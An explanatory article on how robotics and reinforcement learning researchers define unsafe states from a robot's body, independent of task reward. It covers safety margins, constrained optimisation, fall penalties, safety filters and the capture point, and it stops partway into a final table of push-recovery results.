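# Defining unsafe states for physical robots independent of task and reward

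## What does it mean to call a robot's state unsafe, whatever its task?

A robot's state is unsafe regardless of task if it counts as a failure whatever the robot was doing when it got there. During almost any job, a legged robot can topple, push a motor past its rated torque or land on its own camera, and the damage is the same whether it was delivering a parcel or standing still. Robot engineers and researchers who train robots with machine learning therefore try to define unsafe states once, from facts about the robot's body, instead of writing a new list for every job.

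The approach draws on control theory and reinforcement learning. Control theorists mark out a forbidden region of states and design controllers that keep a machine outside it. Much of the urgency comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a higher numerical score, because a system that experiments on real hardware will sometimes try things that break it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the common formal definition, that physical safety means avoiding an "unsafe subset of physical states" of the robot and its environment. Including the environment makes this definition wider than one based on the robot's body alone, and much of the difficulty comes from that difference.

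### One body, three jobs

A humanoid robot in a warehouse might walk around, carry boxes and open doors. Its *state* is its full physical description at one instant: the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt and velocity of the torso, and the forces on the hands and feet. Its *action* is the commands sent to the motors, perhaps fifty times a second. A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into the next action. One test case in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) is a simulated humanoid whose policy takes in 67 numbers and puts out 21.

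A robot's sensors don't fully capture its state. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a physical system usually has no reading of the wear on its motors or joints. A torque limit that suited a new knee may be too high for the same knee two years later, and the sensor data might not reveal the change.

The *reward* is the number that a learning robot tries to maximise, and it depends on the job. It might be speed towards the destination for walking, the box's progress to the right shelf for carrying, or how far the door has swung for opening a door. A *cost* is a number that records safety violations and is kept separate from the reward. Unsafe states can be defined independently of the task because the knee's torque rating and the way the head's height above the floor is measured stay the same even when the reward changes completely.

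Everything that stays fixed is called the robot's *embodiment*, meaning its physical body, including its shape, mass, joints, motors, sensors and materials, and their limits. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, divide it into four parts: the link structure and joint limits, the collision geometry, the limits on velocity, torque and braking, and a "dynamics envelope", which includes stopping distance, the steepest slope the robot can cross and the highest step it can climb. They let different robots share a learned model of how the world behaves, but not these safety properties. So a definition that works for all three of the humanoid's jobs will probably be wrong for a robot with a different build.

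### The unsafe set and the safety margin

The *unsafe set*, which some papers call the failure set, is the set of physical states that the robot must never enter. A list of yes-or-no rules can define it, but most control work uses a *safety margin*, a function g(x) of the state x that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative inside the unsafe set. The margin shrinks as the robot nears the unsafe set, so a controller can respond before the robot enters it, whereas a yes-or-no rule gives no warning until the robot has broken it. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026), for example, the function is a signed distance to the unsafe set.

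Sign conventions for safety constraints vary. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) treats a state as safe when its constraint function is zero or below, so readers need to flip the sign when comparing its formulas with those that use the opposite convention.

A real robot has many limits, in units that don't compare: degrees, newtons, newton-metres. The usual remedy is to normalise each one and take the smallest. If a quantity q has an upper limit L, its normalised margin is

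m(x) = (L − q) / L

which equals 1 when q is zero, 0 at the limit, and drops below zero past it. The overall margin is then g(x) = min(m₁(x), m₂(x), m₃(x)), with as many terms as there are conditions. Here is the humanoid in two states, with limits invented for the illustration. The force on the torso is a *contact force*, meaning the force between a part of the robot and whatever it touches; while the robot carries a box, the box leans on its chest.

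| Condition | Limit | Carrying a box | Margin | Stumbling | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torso tilt | 45° | 9° | 0.80 | 54° | −0.20 |
| Knee torque | 150 N·m | 135 N·m | 0.10 | 60 N·m | 0.60 |
| Contact force on torso | 400 N | 100 N | 0.75 | 0 N | 1.00 |
| Smallest margin, g(x) | | | **0.10** | | **−0.20** |

While holding the box, the robot is only just safe because its knee is close to its limit. In the stumble, its knee and chest are within their limits, but its tilt puts it in the unsafe set. Averaging the three stumbling margins gives about 0.47, which would wrongly suggest that the falling robot is comfortably safe. Taking the minimum means that one broken limit makes the state unsafe, however much slack the others have. Adding a condition can therefore only enlarge the unsafe set or leave it unchanged.

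Normalising doesn't move the boundary, because multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. But it changes which condition appears most urgent while everything is safe, and this affects any learning algorithm that receives only g(x).

*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction for a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. Its g(x) is the smallest of three normalised margins: the trunk's clearance above the local terrain, the tilt of the body, and the contact force on any part other than the feet. The paper defines the robot's task, jumping a 25 cm gap, in a second function, the target margin, which covers progress past the gap and arriving upright on the far side.

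Simulations by Oh and colleagues show that a robot can do well on one of the two functions and much worse on the other. The team ran 1,000 episodes for each of several *safety filters*, components that check each action a policy proposes and replace it when it would lead to the unsafe set. A filter built from g(x) alone kept the robot out of the unsafe set in 85.6% of episodes, but the robot crossed the gap in only 0.8%. A filter that also aimed at reaching the far side, but ignored what came after, got the robot across in 87.4% of episodes and kept it safe in only 63.4%. A task-independent definition should give a high safety score to a robot that never leaves its side of the gap, even though it has done nothing useful, so a high score is not evidence that a robot is competent.

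### Maximising reward without entering the unsafe set

With these pieces the learning problem takes two lines:

maximise, over policies π, the expected value of Σ r(xₜ, aₜ)

subject to g(xₜ) ≥ 0 at every time step t

Here xₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action the policy π chooses in that state, r is the reward, and Σ adds up the rewards over a run. "Expected" means averaged over chance events, such as an uneven floor or an unlucky push. To switch the humanoid from carrying boxes to opening doors, an engineer replaces r and leaves the second line unchanged. OpenAI, which built an early benchmark for such problems, gives the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for getting from A to B as fast as possible, subject to a constraint on how it drives.

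Reinforcement learning researchers more often use a softer version, the constrained Markov decision process. Each safety condition i gets a cost function cᵢ, and the policy must keep the expected total of that cost at or below a threshold dᵢ that a person chooses. The hard version is the special case where the cost is 1 when g(x) is negative and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is zero. Because this cost is never negative, its expected total can be zero only if violations have zero probability.

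The two versions differ when the threshold is above zero. Suppose each time step on the floor adds one unit of cost, and the budget is an average of one unit per run. A policy that completes 99 runs out of 100 without incident and spends 100 time steps on the floor in the other has an average cost of exactly one, so it meets the budget. Meeting it does little to protect a robot whose hip cracks the first time it falls. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that in some real settings people will accept small violations in exchange for a large gain in performance, which seems reasonable for something like motor temperature.

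A legged robot cannot be guaranteed to stay out of unsafe states under all conditions, because a hard enough shove will topple it. Engineers therefore limit the guarantee to an *operational design domain*, a stated range of terrain, pushes and payloads within which the robot must stay safe. Being outside the unsafe set now may also not be enough, because the robot may be unable to avoid entering it later. A humanoid that has tipped too far for any step to catch it is in an *irrecoverable state*, even before it hits anything.

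### Where a safety condition comes from

None of this settles what belongs in the unsafe set, because the same mathematics works for any set of states. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) defines a set of unsafe states without reference to the reward, and labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading into that set on the next step. This formalism is independent of the task, but the unsafe states in one of its experiments are holes in the ice of a toy grid world with no robot body.

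Unsafe conditions can be sorted by what would have to change to alter them. Some depend on the robot's body, so changing them requires rebuilding the robot. The clearest cases are limits on joint position, speed and torque. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (2025) groups these as limits that the hardware manufacturer generally sets and that leave the robot inoperative if violated. Falling also depends on the body.

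Others come from the **surroundings**, such as walls, obstacles and zones the robot may not enter. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) deals with a four-legged robot in unfamiliar places, and labels its unsafe set by environment because nobody can know the collision states before the robot arrives. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), the margin takes the context as an extra input, so a differently shaped racetrack produces a different unsafe set for the same vehicle. Oh and colleagues use both kinds in one paper. Besides the Go2, with its tilt and contact forces, they test a small race car whose g(x) is the smaller of its clearance to the track boundary and its clearance to the opponent, so the car's unsafe set changes if the boundary moves.

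Other unsafe conditions depend on the **meaning** of the situation. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a blanket on a space heater. Every position, speed and force can be within limits, but the room may still burn down, because the danger depends on what a heater is for.

Existing lists of constraints often mix these sources. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026), on a bicycle robot that drives, balances and jumps, describes conditions that immediately end a training run. They include motor torque above the maximum rating, wheel speed above a safe value and any contact between the main body and the ground, all of which apply whatever the robot's task. The same list includes deviating too far from the reference motion, the movement the robot was supposed to copy. This condition changes when the robot is given a new motion, so it is part of the task, even though it ends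 the run just as a torque overload does.

Even body conditions can depend slightly on the surroundings. The limit on the Go2's trunk clearance is a property of its body, but the clearance is measured from the local terrain, so the robot needs the ground's position to compute its margin.

### Zones in the world, limits of the body

The best-known benchmarks have a cost signal, which is separate from the reward by definition, but they lack a task-independent notion of safety based on the robot's body.

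*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, which has three simulated robots and three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box. The simplest robot is a point that turns and moves on a plane. Reward and cost are separate signals. The robot can incur a cost for entering "hazards" (circles on the ground), for unsafe interactions with "vases" (fragile blocks), "pillars" (fixed obstacles) or "gremlins" (moving objects), and for pressing the wrong button. By default, the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

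These costs have very little to do with the robot. The hazard circles are non-physical, so entering one could not damage any robot. Which button is wrong depends on which one the task has highlighted, so the cost depends partly on the task. The same collision with a vase incurs no cost in the easier constrained version of the goal task but does in the harder version. The nine easiest environments have no unsafe elements or constraints, so no accident the robot could have there would count as unsafe.

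Falling over, the obvious danger for a legged machine, hardly comes up in Safety Gym because its four-legged robot, Doggo, has a design that should keep it upright even when it acts at random. That was a sensible choice for studying exploration around obstacles, but it removes the body's main failure from the problem.

The layout and the goal still conflict. PPO-Lagrangian is an algorithm that raises its penalty for cost until it meets the cost limit, while ordinary PPO ignores cost. Averaged over the 18 constrained environments, PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of PPO's return and reduced violations of the limit to 2.6% of PPO's.

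*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym and added more robots and tasks. Most of its constraints still involve pillars, hazards, vases and gremlins, along with walls used only in the task of running in a circle. It also adds a speed limit, which concerns the robot's own motion, though a high speed damages nothing by itself. *FAITH* (2026) still runs a test on a car from Safety Gym, which it calls a commonly used benchmark. Its larger experiment places a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid near protected regions. The humanoid has 29 joints and a long way to fall, but the safety condition in that experiment concerns where it may go.

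Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, separate the safety of the system itself, such as temperature, contact forces and battery level, from the safety of its environment, such as avoiding moving obstacles. For a simulated humanoid, they proposed limiting joint angles, joint velocities and foot contact forces, and requiring the robot to stay upright and avoid moving obstacles. They also wanted to encourage falls on the pelvis, which implies that a humanoid will sometimes fall and that it matters which part lands first.

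The Real-World RL Suite, the benchmark that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released in 2020, turned this into code, and the humanoid's obstacle condition dropped out. What is left reads like a description of a body:

- every joint angle stays between a lower and an upper limit
- the fastest joint stays below a maximum speed
- the torso stays upright
- contact forces on the head and the torso stay below their own maximums
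- contact force on the feet stays below another

The suite's constraints are described as "intended to avoid self-harm". Nothing on the humanoid's list refers to a goal, a button or a place, and the list would apply unchanged to the warehouse robot in all three of its jobs.

The suite has the weaknesses of a benchmark. Its constraints are binary, so they don't show how close a robot is to violating them. The upright condition requires only that the torso's vertical component be positive, so on the natural reading a robot leaning at 80 degrees passes. A single setting between 0 and 1 tightens or loosens the thresholds to make the problem harder or easier, rather than to match physical limits such as the force at which a head breaks. The learning agents in the constraint experiment ignored the constraints, and the researchers counted the violations. The suite also separates safety from the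 task less clearly for the cart-pole, a cart that swings up and balances a pole, than for the humanoid. One cart-pole constraint limits how fast the pole may turn when it is close to balanced, which seems to have more to do with balancing the pole than with protecting the hardware.

An unsafe condition can be independent of a robot's task without originating in the robot's own body. Ray and colleagues observe that a cost function for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot has to build. That condition is highly independent of the task, but it concerns the human's body rather than the robot's.

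### Harm to the robot, to objects and to people

One event can do several kinds of harm. If the humanoid topples while carrying a box, it may crack its own hip, crush what is in the box and injure the person beside it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues similarly note that people impose constraints for different reasons, including money, keeping a system working for longer, and the immediate physical safety of users and operators. The limits differ with the kind of harm, since a force that leaves no mark on the robot's chest plate could break a person's rib.

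Harm to the robot comes first here because it is the most tractable of the three. The robot's limits are properties of one machine, which engineers can test on a bench, and its own sensors can measure many of the relevant quantities. Harm to an object or a person depends on what the robot touches, which changes from one room to the next. But a robot can respect all its own limits and still hurt someone, since a metal hand can injure a child with a force well below what would strain its wrist.

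## Why keep the definition of unsafe separate from the reward?

Many engineers discourage a robot from falling by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever it falls. This is less trouble than keeping a separate signal for unsafe states, but the right size for the penalty is hard to choose because it depends on what the robot is rewarded for.

### A fall penalty inside the reward

Suppose the warehouse humanoid delivers parcels and can spend one minute in one of three ways. It can stand still, with no chance of falling, walk 60 metres with a 1% chance of falling, or run 150 metres with a 20% chance. These figures are invented, and the distances are averages that already account for falls. The reward is one point per metre, and each fall subtracts w points, so the expected score is the distance minus w times the chance of a fall.

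| Penalty w | Stand | Walk | Run | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 59 | 130 | Run |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50 | −50 | Walk |
| 10,000 | 0 | −40 | −1,850 | Stand |

With a penalty of 100, training favours running, and the robot falls in one trial out of five. Raising the penalty to 10,000 makes never moving the best-scoring behaviour. Walking scores best only if the penalty is between about 474 and 6,000.

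Suppose the job is instead to open doors, and the robot earns 4 points for walking to a door or 5 for running there and finishing sooner. The body, the gaits and the chances of falling are the same as before, but walking is now the best choice only if the penalty w is between about 5 and 400. This range doesn't overlap with the one for parcels, so no single penalty makes the robot walk in both jobs. With the penalty of 1,000 that suited parcels, the robot would stand still, because a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points is an expected loss of 10 points, and walking to the door earns only 4.

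An engineer could fix this by multiplying the door reward by 15, so that a penalty of 1,000 suits both jobs, but that is equivalent to retuning the penalty weight for each task.

A limit stated in falls avoids the problem. "At most one fall per 100 trials" rules out running and allows walking, which is then the best remaining choice for both the parcel and door tasks. Somebody still has to pick the 1% limit, but they can base it on damage to hip joints and repair costs, without deciding how much the door task is worth. PPO-Lagrangian still uses a penalty internally, but nobody has to choose its weight.

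### How large does a penalty have to be?

Another way out would be a penalty so large that the task reward stops mattering. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, worked out how large that is. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and look for the mildest penalty at which the best-scoring policy also has the lowest achievable chance of ending somewhere unsafe. Their answer, which they call the Minmax penalty, is

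R̄ = min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C }

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards the task can pay on one step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. To compute it, compare two policies at the state where their chances of avoiding the unsafe states differ most, and then take the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. (The minimum has to skip pairs that are equally safe, or two harmless routes to the same door would make C zero.)

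Roughly, a risky policy can gain at most R_max − R_min in task reward on each of the D steps of the longest run, or D(R_max − R_min) in total. The extra risk it takes may be as small as C, so C times the penalty has to exceed that total.

The paper's smallest example has four states. An unsafe state is one step from the start, the goal is two steps away, and the agent loses a point per step. If it also loses one point for entering the unsafe state, the best policy goes straight there, because that ends the run soonest. With D = 2 and C = 1, the formula gives a penalty of −2, and any heavier penalty makes the goal the better choice. More random moves lower C, and dividing by a C of 0.2 makes the penalty five times as large. When C reaches zero, no penalty helps, because the agent's choices no longer affect where it ends up.

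The theorem's converse, that any penalty milder than R̄ makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task reward, looks too strong as stated. If reaching the goal in the four-state example is worth 10 points, the formula gives a penalty of 22, yet with a penalty of only 1 the agent still scores higher by going to the goal (9 points) than by entering the unsafe state (−1). It seems safer to treat the Minmax penalty as large enough, but not necessarily the smallest that works.

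Several of the assumptions matter for robots. Unsafe states must end the run, which suits a fall in a simulator but not an overheating motor. Policies that never finish must score arbitrarily badly, which excludes by assumption the humanoid that stands still forever, one of the two problems in the parcel example. The formula also depends on R_min and R_max, so "whatever the task reward" means any reward within those bounds. If a new job multiplies every reward by ten, the required penalty also grows tenfold.

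D and C are hard to compute for a real robot because both range over every policy that finishes. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the learning algorithm track the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, and use the gap between them as the penalty. In a version of Safety Gym's goal task where touching a hazard ended the run, this method failed far less often than an ordinary learning algorithm and two algorithms with a cost limit of zero, but its returns were also lower. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, uses this rule as the whole method and adds no new settings to tune. The engineer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but the penalty is based on value estimates for the current task, so it must be estimated again for each new task, and only the list of unsafe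 states carries over.

### Definition, enforcement and training data

"Task-independent" can therefore describe three separate parts of a safety method, and people often run them together:

- **The definition.** The list of unsafe states doesn't mention the job.
- **The enforcement.** Whatever keeps the robot out of those states, such as a penalty or a filter, works unchanged when the reward changes.
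- **The training data.** The experience behind a learned detector, filter or protective policy didn't come from a robot doing one particular job.

A method can have any of these without the others. *ROSARL* takes a fixed list of unsafe states, but its penalty and experience come from the task. Conversely, a filter might work with any policy and yet stop the robot from crossing a painted line that matters in only one game. Training data is probably the easiest to overlook. Even with a general definition of a fall, a detector trained only on walking robots may fail on one that is kneeling to lift a box.

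### One safety term for four tasks

*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) reused one safety formula across four tasks on a real Tiago, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base. The robot learned to wipe marks off a whiteboard, to do the same with an obstacle in the way, to push rubbish across a table into a tray, and to sweep rubbish into a bag held in its gripper.

Training had two stages. In a crude simulator, with no task reward at all, the robot first learned a repertoire of distinct movements, such as shifting its base or touching the board. The real robot then learned by trial and error which of these movements to choose for a given job. During the simulated stage the robot earned a bonus for variety plus a safety term:

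r_safe = −0.01‖a‖² − 0.1‖a − a_prev‖² − 0.2·[collision] − 0.05·[excessive force]

Here a is the current list of 17 commands and a_prev is the previous list. Each bracket is 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 otherwise. So the formula discourages large actions, abrupt changes of action, collisions and excessive force. Hu and colleagues used the same formula in every environment.

The table gives successes out of ten after training, followed by the number of safety violations during about 50 minutes of training on the real robot.

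| Task | SLAC | Learning from scratch | Simulator policy, tuned on the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whiteboard | 9, 1 violation | 0, 8 violations | 4, 34 violations |
| Whiteboard with obstacle | 8, 4 violations | 0, 22 violations | 2, 37 violations |
| Rubbish to tray | 9, 0 violations | 0, 6 violations | 3, 26 violations |
| Rubbish to bag | 7, 0 violations | 0, 9 violations | 0, 33 violations |

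That is five violations in total, against 45 and 130. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the safety term, because SLAC also uses a different set of movements and a different learning algorithm from the other methods. Hu and colleagues tested versions without several of those components, but not one without the safety term.

The formula is independent of the task, but it is still a reward and doesn't define a set of unsafe states. Two of its four terms concern commands instead of physical states, and every term can be traded off against the others. For example, a change of action with a squared size of 2 receives the same penalty as a collision. The same weights probably worked across tasks because, in the simulated stage, they had to be balanced only against the bonus for variety, which has the same form in every task. In the second stage, the penalties are again tied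 to the task, since the reward for each of the four jobs has its own penalty for collisions and large contact forces.

The training data depends on the environment but not on the task. Each repertoire comes from practice in a simulated copy of the scene, so the two whiteboard jobs share one repertoire and the two table jobs share another. Hu and colleagues call the result "environment-aware but task-agnostic", which seems right.

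### A protective policy with the task inside it

An older system shows how easily task information gets into a component meant only for protection. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) trained two policies for each of several simulated legged robots. A task policy made the robot move forward quickly, and a protective policy kept it from falling. A third network estimated how safe the robot was and switched between the two policies. The aim was to transfer both policies to an unfamiliar environment while allowing at most two unsafe trials.

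Their definition of safe requires that only the feet touch the ground, that the body stay above a minimum height, and that its roll, pitch and yaw stay within limits. The yaw limit differs from the others because it restricts the direction the robot faces. For the simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, the limit is 1.0, or about 57 degrees if the units are radians. Turning further than that takes the robot off the heading the task requires but does not put it in danger of toppling.

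The protective policy's reward contains a constant for staying safe, a term for the size of the actions, and this:

min(R_task, 0)

The protective policy's reward includes a term that is zero while the task reward is positive and becomes negative when the robot works against the task. For the A1, the task reward starts at 1, adds three times the forward speed and subtracts, among other things, five times the sideways distance from a straight line. An A1 standing upright and still, half a metre to the left of its line, has a task reward of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the protective policy loses reward although nothing is wrong. It also loses reward for backing up faster than about a third of a metre per second, even if stepping backwards is the best way to stay upright.

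This term has a small weight, 0.2 against a constant of 4 for staying safe. Yu and colleagues included it because it made the protective policy more compatible with the task policy, which has to take over again afterwards. That is a sensible reason, but if the task changes to walking backwards, the reward for protection changes too.

The task also affects the protective policy through its training data. Nobody knows in advance which states a robot will need rescuing from, so Yu and colleagues ran the task policy with added noise and started the protective policy's training from the states the robot visited. The protective policy was therefore trained on recovering from accidents that happen while the robot is moving forward.

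It worked well for that purpose. In altered environments, the protective policies for three of the robots kept them safe for 75%, 100% and 97% of the maximum run length, compared with 15%, 30% and 17% for the task policies. These results all come from simulation, and the experiments did not test whether the same protective policy would help a robot with a different job.

### Training the filter before the task

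In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the task entirely out of the protective component's reward. In their test, two Unitree Go2 robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field each try to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The safety filter is trained first, in simulation. A protective policy learns to keep the robot safe while an adversary learns to force it into failure, and neither is rewarded for scoring a touchdown. A third network, the critic, learns to estimate how safe each action is. The finished filter allows an action if the critic rates it safe. Otherwise it searches for the closest action that the critic rates safe, and if it finds none, the protective policy takes over.

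Training for the game begins only then, and the filter stays on both during this training and when the robot later plays. The playing policy is rewarded for touchdowns and, early in training, for moving well. It gets no penalty for unsafe actions, because the filter corrects them before the robot carries them out.

Wu and colleagues compared this with four methods that teach safety and the game together, then added their filter to each of the four after training. The figures are percentages from simulated tournaments.

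| Training method | Games won | Games without a violation | Won, filter added later | No violation, filter added later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter first, then game | 76.5 | 90.0 | n/a | n/a |
| End the run at a violation | 56.0 | 84.2 | 51.3 | 87.6 |
| Penalty in the reward | 52.8 | 75.9 | 53.5 | 89.2 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 84.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 | 69.1 | 44.6 | 91.5 |

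A violation loses the game, so the first column partly measures safety. The last two columns avoid this problem. With the filter added, the policy trained with a reward penalty was about as safe as the filter-first policy (89.2% versus 90.0%), but it still won only 53.5% of its games.

A real Go2 then played an attack-and-defence version against a person, with ten rounds in each role. The filter-first policy succeeded in 70% of rounds in each role, and avoided violations in 80% of its attacks and 90% of its defences. The reward-penalty policy succeeded in 30% of its attacks. Constrained policy optimisation produced a defender that committed no violations but also never stopped the human, much like the humanoid that stood still. Ten rounds is a small sample, but the simulated results show the same pattern.

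In this system, enforcement doesn't depend on the task reward, and the filter's training data doesn't come from a policy trained to win. The definition of unsafe is less general, because the safety margin includes the distance to the edge of the field and to the opponent. A Go2 that leaves the field therefore counts as unsafe even though nothing has happened to it. Both experiments use versions of the same game, so they don't show that the filter would work for a robot with a different task.

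### Does the filter cost performance?

The usual objection to separation is that a filter built without regard to the task will interfere with it. According to *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), a conservative filter overrides a competent policy early and often, while a permissive one lets an unreliable policy reach the edge of the safe region, where sudden interventions are disruptive. A policy trained without the filter may also keep proposing the same unsafe action, which the filter keeps overriding, so the robot jitters back and forth.

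For example, in Wu and colleagues' attack-and-defence game, the policies trained by ending the run at each violation won 68.1% of their games. Adding the filter afterwards cut that to 46.0%, and the share of games without a violation didn't improve (69.7% before, 69.1% after).

The reply is to train with the filter on from the start. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run. A perfect filter blocks every action that could make failure unavoidable and never changes any other action. Every safe policy passes through such a filter unaltered, so the best safe policy is still available to a robot that learns with the filter on. Everything the robot does through the filter is safe, so it can't do better than the best safe policy. Training that finds the optimum with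 the filter on has therefore found the best safe policy.

The filtered policy is compared with the best *safe* policy. If a humanoid can cover 150 metres only by running, and running causes falls, the filter will reduce the distance it covers, but so would any other method of forbidding falls.

Real filters aren't perfect. Oh and colleagues tested two on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. The first used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. The second simulated what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then tried to stop, and it allowed no violations across five training runs on each of two tasks. With either filter, final performance was at least as good as with the unfiltered methods. But the second filter relies on a stopped car being safe, and a humanoid can't safely stop mid-stride. The filter for the Go2,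 which had to rely on a learned estimate, still left violations in about a tenth of games.

A policy trained with a safety filter may also come to depend on it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that such a policy may perform badly without the filter, but argues that this is not a problem as long as the filter stays on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) says that the agent "learns an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment". The policy therefore has to be deployed with the filter, and if the filter fails, the robot is controlled by a policy that has never had to keep it upright on its own.

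Markgraf and colleagues also explain why such a policy can be slow to improve. If the filter replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, many different unsafe actions become the same movement and earn the same reward, so an action that is far from safe scores no worse than one that is almost safe. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, but that penalty needs a weight. Markgraf and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 2.0, and on a pendulum task the larger ones could make performance much worse. This is a milder form of the original weighting problem, because a badly chosen weight slows the robot's learning but the filter still blocks the fall.

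Oh and colleagues note that engineers need to compute the filter only once for any number of task policies, provided that the unsafe set and how the robot responds to its actions stay the same. Replacing a reward for walking with a reward for opening doors changes neither. Putting a 15-kilogram box in the humanoid's arms doesn't change the definition of a fall, but it moves the robot's centre of mass. The robot may then be unable to recover from a lean that it could have recovered from with empty hands, and a filter trained without the box could fail to prevent that lean.

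## How is toppling turned into something a robot can measure?

A robot standing still topples when its *centre of mass* is no longer above its *support area*. The centre of mass is the average position of the robot's mass, and gravity acts on the robot as if its whole weight were at that point. The support area is the patch of floor inside a string stretched tight around every point where the robot touches the ground. For a humanoid on two feet, that includes both soles and the gap between them.

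### The angle at which a still robot tips

Imagine a rigid robot that leans slowly over one edge of its support area. Before it leans, its centre of mass is at height h and a horizontal distance b inside that edge, so its weight holds it down on its base. After it has leaned by an angle θ, the horizontal distance has shrunk to b cos θ − h sin θ. When that reaches zero the robot balances on the edge, and any further lean makes its weight pull it over. The *static tipping angle* is therefore

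θ = arctan(b / h)

The mass cancels out, so a heavy robot and a light one with the same proportions tip at the same angle. A wheeled robot with a half-width of 0.17 m and a centre of mass 0.6 m up tips at about 16 degrees. A standing humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.7 m up and 0.10 m behind the front of its feet tips forward at about 8 degrees. *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids* (2020) gives dimensions for a real humanoid, the 137 kg Valkyrie. Its support area is 0.26 m from front to back and 0.38 m across, and its centre of mass is 1.1 m up, so it would tip at about 7 degrees forwards and 10 degrees sideways.

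These angles apply to a rigid body, but a humanoid can bend. It can bow 45 degrees at the waist and stay balanced by pushing its hips back. It can also lean forward from the ankles until it falls, with its torso still vertical. Torso tilt is easy to measure, but it is only a stand-in for the position of the centre of mass.

### Why speed matters too

A robot can be upright and still be about to fall because it is moving. The *capture point* is the place on the ground where a moving robot would have to step to come to rest. *Dynamic Walking* (2020), a review of research on two-legged robots, credits Pratt and Hof with introducing the idea independently.

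Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *HULK*, derive it from a simple model, in which the robot is a single mass that stays at a constant height h above the floor. Let c be the horizontal position of the mass, p the point where the floor pushes back, and g the strength of gravity (here an acceleration, not the safety margin g(x)). The mass then accelerates away from the support point:

c″ = (g / h)(c − p)

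Write ω for √(g/h), c₀ for the starting position and v for the starting speed. If p stays fixed, the solution is

c(t) − p = ½(c₀ − p + v/ω)e^(ωt) + ½(c₀ − p − v/ω)e^(−ωt)

The second term dies away. The first grows without limit, which means a fall, unless its bracket is zero. That happens only if the support point is at

p = c₀ + v√(h/g)

For the humanoid with its centre of mass 0.7 m up, a speed of 0.5 m/s puts the capture point about 0.13 m ahead. The robot's foot reaches only 0.10 m ahead, so it can't stop by pressing down with its toes and has to step. It can stop without stepping only at speeds up to about 0.37 m/s. *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids* uses the same model to estimate the largest sudden push that Valkyrie can absorb without stepping, which is 53 newton-seconds from the front or back and 78 from the side. A push of 53 newton-seconds changes Valkyrie's speed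 by only about 0.39 m/s.

The capture point is harder to measure than tilt. *Humanoid Robot Pitch Axis Stabilization using Linear Quadratic Regulator with Fuzzy Logic* (2020) points out that no sensor directly measures the velocity of the centre of mass, and estimates it from the body's rotation rate, measured by a gyroscope. This works for a robot pivoting about its ankles, but the gyroscope would read zero if the robot glided forward without rotating. The robot also needs an estimate of any outside force. A steady horizontal force F at height z requires the support to shift by Fz/(mg), according to the moment balance that Dang and colleagues use to place the feet. For a 50 kg robot, a 40 N pull at a height of 1 m uses up 8 of the 10 centimetres of support in front of its centre of mass.

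The obvious rule would be to call a state unsafe whenever the capture point is outside the support area. That would be too strict, because people and robots take recovery steps all the time. Dang and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to carry heavy loads and used a more forgiving margin:

margin = 1 − (distance from the capture point to the support region) / (largest distance allowed)

This support region includes the places where the feet are about to land. The margin also allows some tolerance, so it is still positive when the capture point is slightly outside the region.

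They also tested five controllers in simulation by pushing the robot's torso for one second at a time, with forces from 50 to 130 N. In the table, the capture-point figure is the worst distance in each trial, averaged over trials. A negative number means the capture point was outside the area around the two feet.

| Controller | Worst capture-point margin | Peak torso tilt at 50 N | Largest push survived from every direction |
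| --- | --- | --- | --- |
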